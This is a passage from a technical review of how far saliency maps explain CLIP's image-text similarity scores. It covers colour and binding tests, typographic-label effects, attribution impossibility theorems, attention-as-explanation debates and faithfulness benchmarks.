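The size of the target affects these cosines. An even map has a cosine of $\sqrt{p}$ with an outline that covers a share $p$ of the image, so it scores 0.3 when the target covers 9% and 0.1 when it covers 1%. This lowers the score of a word like "left" if it picks out one small object. But target size can't explain colour's lead. CLEVR has eight colours but only three shapes and two materials, so a colour word usually picks out fewer objects than a shape or material word, which would tend to lower its cosine.

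The other measures mostly agree on the order, with colour first on four of the five, but the absolute values are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.04 for colour, which would fit a cosine of 0.67 only if the named objects filled almost half of the image. Objects in CLEVR are much smaller than that.

Tests of the model's choices give the same order without using maps. For *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) built 1,776 pairs of nearly identical synthetic images, each pair with two captions that differ in one phrase. In one pair, a tin on a cart is red in the first image and blue in the second. A model passes if it scores both correct pairings of image and caption higher than both wrong ones, which would happen by chance 16.7% of the time. The table compares their results for CLIP ViT-B/32 with the map results, which come from ViT-B/16.

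| Property | Map's cosine with the right objects | Pairs passed when only this property changes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 | 20.4% |
| Shape | 0.60 | 2.6% |
| Material | 0.58 | 1.7% |
| Size | 0.46 | not tested |
| Position | 0.28 | 0.3% |

The agreement is good evidence that the maps reflect something that affects the score. CLIP also passed only 5.9% of the pairs in which one object in the scene was replaced with a different one, so it detected a change of colour more often than a change of object. This result is some of the best support for the view. However, the scenes contain about 20 objects on average, and the replaced object may be a small part of the picture.

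Newer models with the same two-encoder design don't all share this preference. The best of the 22 that Delisle and Perona tested, a version of Google's SigLIP-2, passed 36.2% of the colour changes, 29.7% of the object changes and 48.8% of the action changes. It passed only 13.9% overall, because it failed almost every change of position, number or state.

The scores fall below chance because CLIP tends to choose the same preposition whatever the image shows. Delisle and Perona analysed an older test, What's Up, in which CLIP ViT-B/32 chooses between opposite prepositions. It was right for 90.7% of the images where "left of" was correct and for 11.2% of those where "right of" was correct. Choosing "left of" for both images of a pair gets one right and the other wrong, so CLIP fails the pair. A map can show little about a word whose effect on the score is nearly constant, which fits the result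 for "left sphere".

### Phrases that behave like sums of their words

Zhao and colleagues also compared the map for a phrase with the maps for its separate words, using 60 COCO photographs. Half of the phrases combined a noun with an adjective, and the rest combined a noun with a verb. Each noun appeared once with a word that fitted the photograph, as in "young horse", and once with a word that didn't, as in "white horse".

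Adding the two word maps closely reproduced the phrase map, with average cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.98. Taking the larger of the two values at each point did almost as well (0.93 to 0.97), but multiplying the maps did much worse (0.54 to 0.79). Multiplication leaves heat only where both words fit, roughly as expected if CLIP responded to a single thing that was both white and a horse.

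In a photograph without a white horse, the map for "white" highlighted nothing, while the map for "white horse" still highlighted a horse. Similarly, adding a wrong word to the noun usually lowered CLIP's score only slightly, while adding a fitting word usually raised it. CLIP seems to raise the score for the part of a phrase that fits and lower it only slightly for the rest.

This looks like word-by-word matching, but Zhao and colleagues read it as a strength. A model that can separate concepts and add them up can handle combinations it has never seen. For example, it could match a picture of a purple giraffe after learning "purple" and "giraffe" from different photographs. They suggest that this could be the source of CLIP's strong zero-shot ability. The result fits both readings. Adding up concepts works well when a picture has one main object but fails when the caption depends on which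 property belongs to which object.

The method also makes some of this additivity unavoidable. In a Grad-ECLIP map, the text enters only through the gradient of the cosine, and that gradient is linear in the text vector once the vector has length 1. For a fixed image, the heat on patch $i$ is therefore

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u_i \cdot \hat{F}_T\big)$$

where $\hat{F}_T$ is the text vector at length 1 and $u_i$ depends only on the image. If the text encoder places "young horse" close to a weighted sum of "young" and "horse", the map for the phrase will be close to a weighted sum of the two word maps, apart from the clipping of negative values. The experiment therefore tells us mostly how the text encoder combines words. It reveals much less about how the image encoder represents a young horse.

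*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Grad-CAM maps for CLIP ViT-L/14. In an image with a red square and a green circle, the map for "a green circle" highlighted the circle. For "a green square", which the image did not contain, the heat was split between the two shapes. In another image, the map for "a dog" highlighted the dog, but the heat for "a dog behind a pot" was scattered over the dog, the pot and the background.

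These are single examples from a method that did badly in Zhao and colleagues' faithfulness tests. Split heat also isn't clearly a mistake. Each shape matches half of the phrase, so both might add to the caption's score even if the model correctly detected that there was no green square. The more important test is whether the model scores the true caption higher than the false one, and a map for one caption can't show that.

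### Captions with their attributes exchanged

Researchers test whether a model relies on single words by swapping the properties of two objects in a caption. For example, "an orange square and a blue triangle" becomes "a blue square and an orange triangle", which contains the same words. A bag-of-words model, which treats a caption as an unordered collection of words, can only guess which caption matches the image. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP chose the right caption for 56%, 51% and 50% of the images in three synthetic datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

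The newest results are no better. When Delisle and Perona exchanged the colours of two objects in both image and caption, 21 of their 22 models passed at most 5.8% of the pairs. All 22 did better when a single object changed colour, passing between 17.2% and 52.4% of the pairs. They could often detect that a colour was present, but not which object had it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which processes the image and text together, passed 42.5% of a sample of 200 pairs from the whole benchmark. Its score isn't directly comparable because it chose between two options at a time, but it shows that many of the distinctions are visible in the images.

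CLIP's training gives it little reason to learn such distinctions. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, compares a model that matches properties to objects with one that ignores the pairing but is otherwise the same. The difference in their training loss is at most

$$(\pi + \pi_{\mathrm{impl}})\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong captions in training that are deliberately swapped versions of the right one, and $\pi_{\mathrm{impl}}$ is the chance that a random wrong caption contains the same words as the right one. The last term is tiny if the model easily separates captions with different words. If one wrong caption in 10,000 had the same words as the right one, ignoring the pairing would raise the loss by about 0.00007. Lo's proof covers a simplified loss with one wrong caption at a time, whereas CLIP compares each image with thousands of captions.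 But in both cases, random web captions rarely include a swapped version of the right one.

More suitable training helps. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a gain of 21.9% over ordinary CLIP on ARO-Order, a test of sensitivity to word order. The one exception among the 22 models in CompoSET was DreamLIP, which was trained on much more detailed captions and passed 18.6% of the colour exchanges, slightly above chance.

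The failure also lies less in the encoders than in the comparison between them. Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read the colour of a named object from CLIP's vectors for CLEVR scenes. The classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image vector and 100% from the text vector, while guessing would be right 12% of the time. With encoders they had trained to register colours without linking them to objects, accuracy was only 66% and 85%. So CLIP's image vector does record which object is red, but its cosine with the text vector barely reflects this. According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), CLIP stores these links differently for different combinations of concepts, which makes it hard for the two encoders to learn a shared scheme.

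A map of the similarity score can't show information that the score ignores, so the map for "left sphere" may accurately explain the match and still be a poor guide to what the image encoder has represented. A model could also identify every sphere, dog and bicycle in a picture while making little or no use of "left", because recognising an object doesn't require knowing where it is. These tests are strong evidence against the claim that CLIP's score reflects the meaning of a whole caption, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it responds to the things a caption names.

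### Context and the number of attention heads

How much context these maps show depends on the number of attention heads used to make them. Zhao and colleagues run the attention layer with a single head. With the usual 12 heads, the map for an object also highlighted some of its surroundings. They suggest that multiple heads help the model take in context, while a single head selects the most important information.

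This makes the maps cleaner, but CLIP computes its scores with all 12 heads, so the published maps may understate how much the score depends on the surroundings. A map that highlights only a dog is weak evidence that CLIP ignored the lawn if a map made with all the heads would have highlighted part of the lawn too.

### Words printed in the picture

CLIP can also match an image to a caption by reading text in the image. In 2021 Goh and colleagues showed that a handwritten label could make CLIP classify an object as whatever was written on the label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on using such text to attack household robots, reports that they called this behaviour "reading first, looking later". In their best-known example, which *gScoreCAM* reproduces, CLIP classified a green apple as "Granny Smith" with a probability of 85.6%. Putting a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple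 lowered that probability to 0.1% and raised the probability of "iPod" to 99.7%.

Typographic attacks, which add misleading text to an image, still work. *Not What You Asked For* cites a benchmark called SCAM, on which 99 vision-language models lost 26% of their accuracy on average. Larger models that use CLIP as their image encoder inherit the weakness. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that changing the parts of the encoder that carry written words made several such models better at answering questions about images with misleading text.

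The maps in *gScoreCAM* come from a convolutional version of CLIP. The map for "Granny Smith" highlights the apple, the map for "iPod" highlights its label, and a third map highlights the fence behind them. The paper concludes that CLIP wasn't really fooled, because the picture contains several things and the test allows only one answer.

The point about the test is fair, but it doesn't explain why the label had so much more influence. Like other rescaled relevance maps, these two don't show which match was stronger, because both look equally definite.

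A written label is hard to classify as a cue. It is arguably semantic rather than a surface feature, because the model has to recognise the letters and connect the word with its meaning. It is also often a good cue, since the label on a tin may be the only way to tell what is inside. But the word "iPod" is evidence that a word is present, not that a music player is. Heat on the label therefore supports the claim that CLIP responds to meaning, and counts against the claim that it responds to the depicted object.

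Experiments inside the model suggest that CLIP's abilities to read words and recognise objects are largely separate. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect of misleading text to particular attention heads in the later half of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about written words to the class token. Switching them off improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on ImageNet pictures with misleading text and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads in five versions of CLIP without using labelled data. Their intervention improved accuracy by up to 46.9% and lowered it by at most 1% on ordinary images. CLIP can therefore recognise most objects without these heads, but when they are active, a printed word can override that recognition.

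## The view that a saliency map is weak evidence of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of map to argue both that CLIP has learned concrete visual concepts and that it relies more on colour than on shape. Some researchers would expect this, because they think a map leaves out most of what the two sides disagree about and viewers supply the rest from whichever explanation they already find likely.

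### From a place to an explanation

Even a perfectly accurate saliency map for "banana" would show only how much each square of the image contributed to CLIP's score. The kind of fruit, its yellow colour and its curved shape all occupy the same squares, so anyone who concludes from the map that CLIP recognised a banana has to assume that the colour and shape didn't raise the score.

A map also doesn't show how the model combined its evidence. For example, two toy models could score a photograph for "a person with a frisbee", where one square holds evidence of a person, $x_1 = 1$, and another holds evidence of a frisbee, $x_2 = 1$. The first model adds the cues, $x_1 + x_2$, and the second computes $2x_1x_2$, which is zero unless both cues are present. Both models return 2, and a relevance rule that splits products equally gives each square a relevance of 1 in both. SHAP and Integrated Gradients,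 two widely used methods, give the same values if they start from an empty image. SHAP averages how much each input changes the output when it is added, over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Integrated Gradients sums the gradient along a straight path from the empty image to the real one. The two models therefore have identical maps, even though covering the frisbee would lower the first model's output to 1 and the second's to 0.

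Claims about reasoning are largely claims about what would happen after such changes, and a map of one unchanged photograph doesn't contain the results.

People tend to fill in what a saliency map leaves out. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, found that maps led participants to notice the highlighted features and suggest that they were important for the classification. It warns that maps may also lead people to underestimate important attributes that aren't highlighted. A picture's overall colour tone is one such attribute, because it has no specific location for a map to highlight.

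Viewers are most likely to read too much into a saliency map when it highlights what they expected. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes an "illusion of interpretability" in which clinicians infer a mechanism from a map, particularly when the map agrees with their intuition. Doctors often use the border of a lesion to diagnose skin cancer, so a map that merely traces edges could look clinically meaningful, as *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* points out. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* likewise argues that highlighting a segment of a heart recording doesn't prove that the algorithm reasons from known pathology.

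The support for this view comes mostly from warnings in reviews of medical classifiers, not from measurements on CLIP. People predicted CLIP's choices better with Grad-ECLIP maps, but they could have done so while holding a wrong explanation of those choices, so that result doesn't refute this view.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also gives a mathematical argument against some of these methods. An attribution gives each input feature a score, and people may use these scores to infer how the model would respond to a change in the input. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a classifier's output depends on a watermark in an X-ray. The paper proves that methods with two particular properties can be no better than guessing at such questions.

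One property is completeness. The attributions $\Phi_j$ have to sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

The other property is linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

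Even a model $f$ with a single input shows the problem. Suppose the input is the amount of yellow in a picture, with a value of 0.6 for the picture being explained and 0 for the baseline. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal $f(0.6) - f(0)$.

| Model | Output with no yellow | Output at 0.6 | Attribution of yellow | Effect of slightly more yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output rises |
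| B, peaks at 0.4 and then falls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output falls |
| C, same as A near 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. Models A and C respond the same way to pictures close to this one, yet C's attribution suggests that yellow didn't matter.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can build such pairs for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, provided the class of possible models is rich enough. Ordinary neural networks are. They state the result in terms of a user who tests one hypothesis about the model against another:

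$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem gives both chances for the least favourable model, and a trained network may be easier to interpret. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image result is weak evidence about CLIP maps, because the features in that test were single pixels. One pixel usually has almost no effect on a classifier,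 whereas a square in ViT-B/16 contains 256 pixels.

Gradient-weighted attention is neither complete nor linear. It has no baseline, and its entries are never negative, so they can't sum to a negative difference. Linearity fails because the method uses the attention weights inside the network, and two networks that return the same output for every image could still have different attention weights, and so different maps. Relevance rules that conserve the score come closer to completeness, but their maps can also change when a network groups the same multiplications differently. The theorem as stated therefore applies to neither family of methods.

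The proof of failure doesn't apply to gradient-weighted attention, but that doesn't prove the method works. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient of the output with respect to the input can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. This guarantee doesn't cover gradient-weighted attention, because that method uses gradients with respect to attention weights rather than the input.

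A more recent theory explains why one map may reveal so little about other images. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone does not. Their simplest counterexample is a straight line with tiny ripples. The ripples hardly change any output, but they can change the gradient at a given point in any direction, so the gradient there tells us nothing about the predictions elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if we know that it can only change slowly.

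Günther and colleagues prove this for tabular data, leave images to future work, and don't analyse attention-based maps. But a map for CLIP has a similar limitation because it comes from one image and one text, and CLIP's training puts no explicit limit on how quickly the model's behaviour may change as those inputs change. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing information about the model's stability alongside explanations.

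The other remedy, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is to run the model on changed inputs. This takes many runs if no particular cue is suspected. For a ten-pixel watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Someone who suspects a specific cue, such as the yellow of a banana, can test it with far fewer images.

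### Attention as explanation

Researchers on language models had already disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly tested recurrent networks, which mix information between words before applying attention. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.37, compared with 0.65 in a simpler model that kept the words separate. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. In one negative review the model attended to "waste", but attending to "was" gave the same output, and they warn against building "just-so stories" on such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the replacement test, because the network learned its weights together with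 its other parts and nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the substitutes. They regard attention as one possible explanation among several. When they gave the trained weights to a simpler model that processed each word alone, it scored 0.905 on film reviews, compared with 0.863 for equal weights and 0.700 for weights from a network trained to attend elsewhere. The trained weights therefore contain information about which words matter. The finding most relevant to CLIP is that attention matched gradients less closely when the network had already mixed information between words. CLIP has mixed information between image patches just as much by its last layer, and weighting attention by gradients doesn't undo that.

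In a follow-up study, *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether attention helps people even where it agrees with other measures of importance. They concluded from experiments with people that attention wasn't suitable for increasing people's trust in a model or their reliance on it.

### Seven kinds of map on paintings

Art historians already use CLIP to search image collections, often for things that have no fixed appearance. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) tested seven saliency methods on art-historical material: CLIP Surgery, LeGrad, three methods that weight a network's features by gradients (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM), and two that mask parts of the image and measure the change in the score (ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM). Schneider left out attention-based methods because Jain and Wallace had found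 that attention weights correlate only weakly with what matters for the decision. This is a good reason to omit raw attention and rollout, but a weaker one for omitting gradient-weighted attention, which Chefer and colleagues designed to meet that kind of objection.

The localisation test used two collections of paintings in which people had drawn boxes around figures and symbols. IconArt has ten categories, such as "angel" and "Saint Sebastian", and ArtDL has 59. Schneider drew a box around the largest hot area of each map and counted a success if the area it shared with the hand-drawn box was at least 30% of the total area they covered.

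| Method | Success on IconArt | Success on ArtDL |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8% | 52.3% |
| LeGrad | 27.2% | 43.8% |
| ScoreCAM | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| gScoreCAM | 23.4% | 38.2% |
| LayerCAM | 17.8% | 24.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 13.9% | 26.8% |

These figures are generous because Schneider chose the heat threshold that suited each method best. When the required overlap was 50%, CLIP Surgery's results fell to 14.8% and 30.2%. On IconArt, with the easier overlap requirement, CLIP Surgery found 66.2% of large objects but only 8.6% of those that covered less than 1% of the picture, and almost half of the objects were that small. The comparison between methods is also slightly uneven, because LeGrad ran on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and the other six methods ran on a convolutional version.

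In a second study, 33 people, most with only basic knowledge of art history, looked at seven artworks, each with two words. They marked the regions they thought were relevant to a word, then ranked the seven maps by how well each matched their marks. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM had the best average ranks.

Schneider used Kendall's W to measure how far the participants agreed. W is 0 if their rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. W was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet, 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve* and 0.62 for "left foot" in a painting by Ingres. For "lustful", in a portrait of a musician, agreement was low and no method stood out.

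High agreement on "snake" means that participants largely agreed on which map showed the snake best. It doesn't show what CLIP used, because a map would get the same rank whether CLIP had responded to the animal or to its colour. Participants could also be wrong about the painting. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, they often marked other women as the Virgin Mary, and a map that highlighted the same women would have looked better to them than a correct one. The survey therefore measures how well maps fit people's expectations, which critics of the maps regard as the source of the problem.

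Schneider also argues that a map can't show a concept that the model doesn't encode. Schneider's example is the word "thief" in Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*, where a thief hangs on each side of Christ. ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM weakly highlighted both men, while LeGrad highlighted only one man's feet. Schneider infers that CLIP has no general visual concept of a thief, perhaps because crucifixion scenes were rare in its training data and the word has no standard image.

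It's true that if nothing in the model distinguishes thieves from other men, no method can recover the distinction. But a scattered map isn't reliable evidence that the concept is missing. The maps for "thief" came from two versions of CLIP, so the models may have differed as well as the methods. CLIP's evidence may also be spread out, or its image vector may contain information that the similarity score barely uses, as with the colours of named objects in CLEVR scenes. A missing concept can also produce a map that isn't scattered, because a rescaled map has a hottest region even for a word that CLIP can't interpret, and that region may happen to be plausible.

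### Maps of deserts

If viewers supply much of the explanation, maps should become harder to interpret when the highlighted area contains nothing they can name. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. It applies CLIP Surgery to two that were trained much like CLIP, with coordinates in place of captions. GeoCLIP learned from ordinary photographs and SatCLIP from satellite images. CLIP Surgery normally subtracts the features of an empty text. Coordinates have no equivalent, so the researchers used the features of the north pole instead.

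The GeoCLIP maps were fairly easy to read. They highlighted landmarks, vegetation, street signs and sometimes a distinctive lamp post. SatCLIP's maps of cities followed roads, riverbanks and large structures, but the researchers could interpret them only after cropping the highlighted regions from 50 images per city and grouping the crops by appearance. In the rainforest maps, some of the highlighting followed rivers. The researchers found the maps of the Atacama and African deserts "much more difficult to interpret".

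Betti and colleagues suggest that maps are less reliable for satellite images of uniform land. Their examples show only that these maps are harder to interpret, and a map that people can't interpret may still be accurate. SatCLIP might recognise a desert by the colour and grain of the sand, and a map with heat scattered over the sand would then be correct. The maps with lamp posts and bridges seem clearer because viewers can name the highlighted objects, but they have no more information per square than the desert maps.

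An explanation in words instead of places isn't guaranteed to be clear either. The same researchers approximated the location vectors with a vocabulary of about 200 geographical terms. For the Sahara, GeoCLIP's vectors gave "desert" and "wadi", but SatCLIP's gave "orchard" and "butte".

### Raising hypotheses and finding errors

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of this and still find the maps useful, because a map may suggest an explanation that someone then tests by other means. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* gives a good example with X-rays of pacemakers. Most people, including expert cardiologists, have difficulty telling two of the pacemaker models apart. The network could tell them apart, and its map highlighted the feature that distinguished them most clearly. Once people knew where to look, they found the distinction easy. They could check the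 feature for themselves, so the map was useful even without proof of how the network reasoned.

Maps can also reveal that a model depends on the wrong cues. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* considers them better suited to this than to explaining a model. It cites a review in which many systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays used misleading features. Some relied on the marker of a portable X-ray machine, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging* recommends maps for checking that a model of Alzheimer's disease doesn't rely on skull thickness, and for suggesting brain regions to investigate. Even Günther and colleagues think their negative results may not be a big problem for debugging or exploring data. Schneider, too, treats maps as prompts for further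 inquiry.

How much a map tells us depends on the explanations we are comparing. In terms of probability, a map changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{map} \mid \text{explanation 1})}{P(\text{map} \mid \text{explanation 2})}$$

Suppose a saliency map would highlight a banana 90% of the time if CLIP relied on the kind of fruit, 90% of the time if it relied on the colour yellow, and 20% of the time if it relied on the table underneath. A map that highlights the banana then multiplies the odds that CLIP relied on the kind of fruit rather than the table by 4.5, but leaves the odds between the kind of fruit and its colour unchanged. The map is therefore fairly strong evidence about which part of the image CLIP used, but no evidence about which of the banana's properties it used.

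An unexpected saliency map is often more useful than an expected one. A map that highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray is consistent with a model that recognises disease, but also with many that don't. A map that highlights a marker outside the lungs is hard to reconcile with sound diagnosis, so a researcher can test whether the model relies on the marker by covering it and running the model again. The test is still necessary because the fault may lie in the method that made the map.

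Saliency maps are much less useful for finding errors in which the misleading cue occupies the same pixels as the right evidence, such as CLIP's tendency to confuse a yellow aubergine with a lemon.

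## Whether a map reports what drives CLIP's score

Anyone who uses a CLIP map as evidence about entities or colour assumes that the highlighted squares affect the score more than the dark ones, which critics of the maps question. When researchers remove parts of an image and rerun the model, the results mostly support this assumption for maps that use gradients, but less so for raw attention. However, the most accurate gradient method differs from test to test, and maps that have little to do with the model can score well on some popular tests.

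### Deletion and pointing scores on CLIP

Zhao and colleagues compared Grad-ECLIP with earlier methods by averaging the difference between insertion and deletion:

$$\mathrm{IMD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(n)} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{del}}^{(n)}\Big)$$

Here $N = 100$ is the number of steps. $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(n)}$ is CLIP's accuracy when the image shows only the hottest $0.5n$% of its pixels, and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{del}}^{(n)}$ is its accuracy without those pixels. The table gives results for ImageNet labels and COCO captions. For COCO, accuracy is how often CLIP finds the right photograph for a caption. The last column gives pointing-game results on ImageNet photographs.

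| Map | Insertion minus deletion, ImageNet | Insertion minus deletion, COCO | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.134 | −0.046 | 0.12 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer) | 0.025 | −0.017 | 0.47 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.070 | −0.037 | 0.58 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.89 |
| Grad-ECLIP, all squares weighted equally | 0.118 | 0.001 | 0.84 |

A random map would probably score below zero on this measure, although the comparison doesn't include one. At step 20, the insertion image shows 10% of the pixels while the deletion image still has 90%, and the two are equal only at the last step. A positive value means that, on average, CLIP did better with the few pixels the map ranks highest than with the much larger remainder. On ImageNet, Grad-ECLIP's value is clearly positive, while that of gradient-weighted attention is barely above zero. When the maps explain CLIP's predicted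 label rather than the true one, the values fall to 0.113 and −0.007, but Grad-ECLIP still scores higher.

These results come from the paper that introduced Grad-ECLIP, the winning method. The paper also used insertion minus deletion on COCO to choose how many layers Grad-ECLIP should use, which gives the method some advantage in the COCO column. Its significance tests compare the curves step by step, but neighbouring steps differ by only 0.5% of the pixels and are far from independent. With 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the overall order is unlikely to be due to chance, and the choice of settings and of the test itself is a greater concern.

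### Sparse attention as the proposed cause

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak results of attention-based maps to CLIP's sparse attention, which leaves many squares dark even if their content fits the text. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Grad-ECLIP uses only values and gradients when it weights all squares equally, and it still outperforms every competing method on ImageNet. On COCO captions, however, its advantage almost disappears with equal weights, so the matches between queries and keys contain useful information.

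*LeGrad* describes a related problem in OpenCLIP, a public re-creation of CLIP. Raw attention often concentrates on a few background squares, and maps built from it, including those of the Chefer method, highlight the same squares.

Zhao and colleagues also tried ordinary softmax weights in Grad-ECLIP and got a map equivalent to raw attention. Their single-head setting may have made those weights sparser than CLIP's own. With one head, the raw match between two tokens is the sum of the 12 heads' matches divided by $\sqrt{12}$. If all the heads agreed, this would be about 3.5 times the match in a single head of the original model, so the softmax would concentrate the weight on fewer squares.

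A sparse map can still be accurate. If the class token gets nearly all its information from ten squares in the last layer, a map of that layer should highlight only those ten. Deletion also measures the influence that other squares may have had on those ten in earlier layers. It requires a ranking of half the image, which is 98 squares in ViT-B/16, but a map doesn't rank the squares it sets to exactly zero.

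Adding earlier layers doesn't fix this for Grad-ECLIP. On COCO, its insertion score minus its deletion score fell from 0.033 with the last layer alone to −0.044 with the last four layers and −0.147 with all 12. *LeGrad* also reports that using few layers works better for ViT-B/16, but its maps for the larger ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved when they included more. There is therefore some support for using the usual one-layer map with ViT-B/16, the model researchers use most, and less for using it with larger models.

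### Tests by other groups

The *LeGrad* paper tested the Chefer method on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Masking the most relevant pixels first gave an area under the accuracy curve of 20.23 for raw attention, 18.66 for gradient-weighted attention and 15.06 for LeGrad, where lower is better. Masking the least relevant first gave 46.97, 47.91 and 50.24, where higher is better. Gradient-weighted attention beat raw attention on both measures in all four sizes of OpenCLIP and in SigLIP. The gain from adding gradients seems real but modest. LeGrad's lead again comes from the paper that introduced the method, and the comparison didn't include Grad-ECLIP.

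An independent group has compared gradient-weighted attention with Grad-ECLIP twice, and a different method scored higher each time. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, joined four labelled photographs into a two-by-two grid and gave CLIP a text naming one or more of the objects. With one object named, a map's score is roughly the share of its heat that falls on the right photograph, so chance is 0.25. On ViT-B/32, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.68 and gradient-weighted attention 0.61. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, ran the same test on ViT-B/16, where gradient-weighted attention scored 0.77 and Grad-ECLIP 0.71. On MetaCLIP-2, a newer and larger model, gradient-weighted attention scored 0.84 and Grad-ECLIP 0.76.

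The different models or settings such as the starting layer may explain the reversal. Either way, the large gap that Zhao and colleagues found in their pointing game doesn't seem to hold for the two methods in general. One advantage of the grid over single photographs is that a blob in the middle scores only 0.25, because it covers all four pictures equally.

Both methods did much worse when the text named more objects. In the 2026 test, gradient-weighted attention scored 0.77 with one object, 0.46 with two, 0.32 with three and 0.25 with four. Most of this drop comes from how the maps were scored, since each word's heat should fall on that word's own picture, but an ordinary map has only one value per square for the whole text. If those values are never negative, the best possible score is 1/2 with two objects, 1/3 with three and 1/4 with four, and the observed scores are close to these limits.

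The low scores therefore mean that one map for a long caption can't show which word matched which region, not that the heat fell on the wrong pictures. To recover these matches, Baniecki and colleagues remade the map with different words masked and measured how each word changed the heat. With four objects, gradient-weighted attention then scored 0.90 and Grad-ECLIP scored 0.84.

In the 2025 paper, Baniecki and colleagues also tested faithfulness against the similarity score itself. They masked random sets of image squares and words, added up the map's values for whatever remained, and checked whether the sums ranked the masked pairs in the same order as CLIP's scores did. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for the earlier methods across 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. The maps therefore carry information about the score, but they often rank two masked versions of a photograph wrongly.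 The test covers words as well as squares, so inaccurate word scores may account for part of the error.

The paper's own method, FIxLIP, did better, as expected, because it fits its values to the scores of masked inputs. It needs about two million of those scores for one explanation. It also found regions whose removal raised CLIP's score, which the gradient-based maps missed.

### A comparison across two different models

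An earlier paper, *gScoreCAM*, compared its method with the Chefer method. It drew a box around the largest hot area of each map and counted a success if the box overlapped the marked one by at least 50%. On COCO, the Chefer method succeeded in 12.82% of cases and gScoreCAM in 20.83%. The Chefer maps came from CLIP ViT-B/32 and the gScoreCAM maps from RN50x16, a convolutional version of CLIP, so the gap is weaker evidence against the Chefer method than it seems.

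A difference between these numbers could therefore come from the method, the cues the two models use, or the resolution of their maps. ViT-B/32 divides the image into 7 by 7 squares and RN50x16 into 12 by 12, so RN50x16's maps can give a tighter box around a small object. The paper also reports gScoreCAM on ViT-B/32, where the two methods score almost the same.

| Method and model | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet |
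|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer method, ViT-B/32 | 47.79 | 12.82 | 11.80 |
| gScoreCAM, ViT-B/32 | 45.26 | 12.73 | 10.67 |
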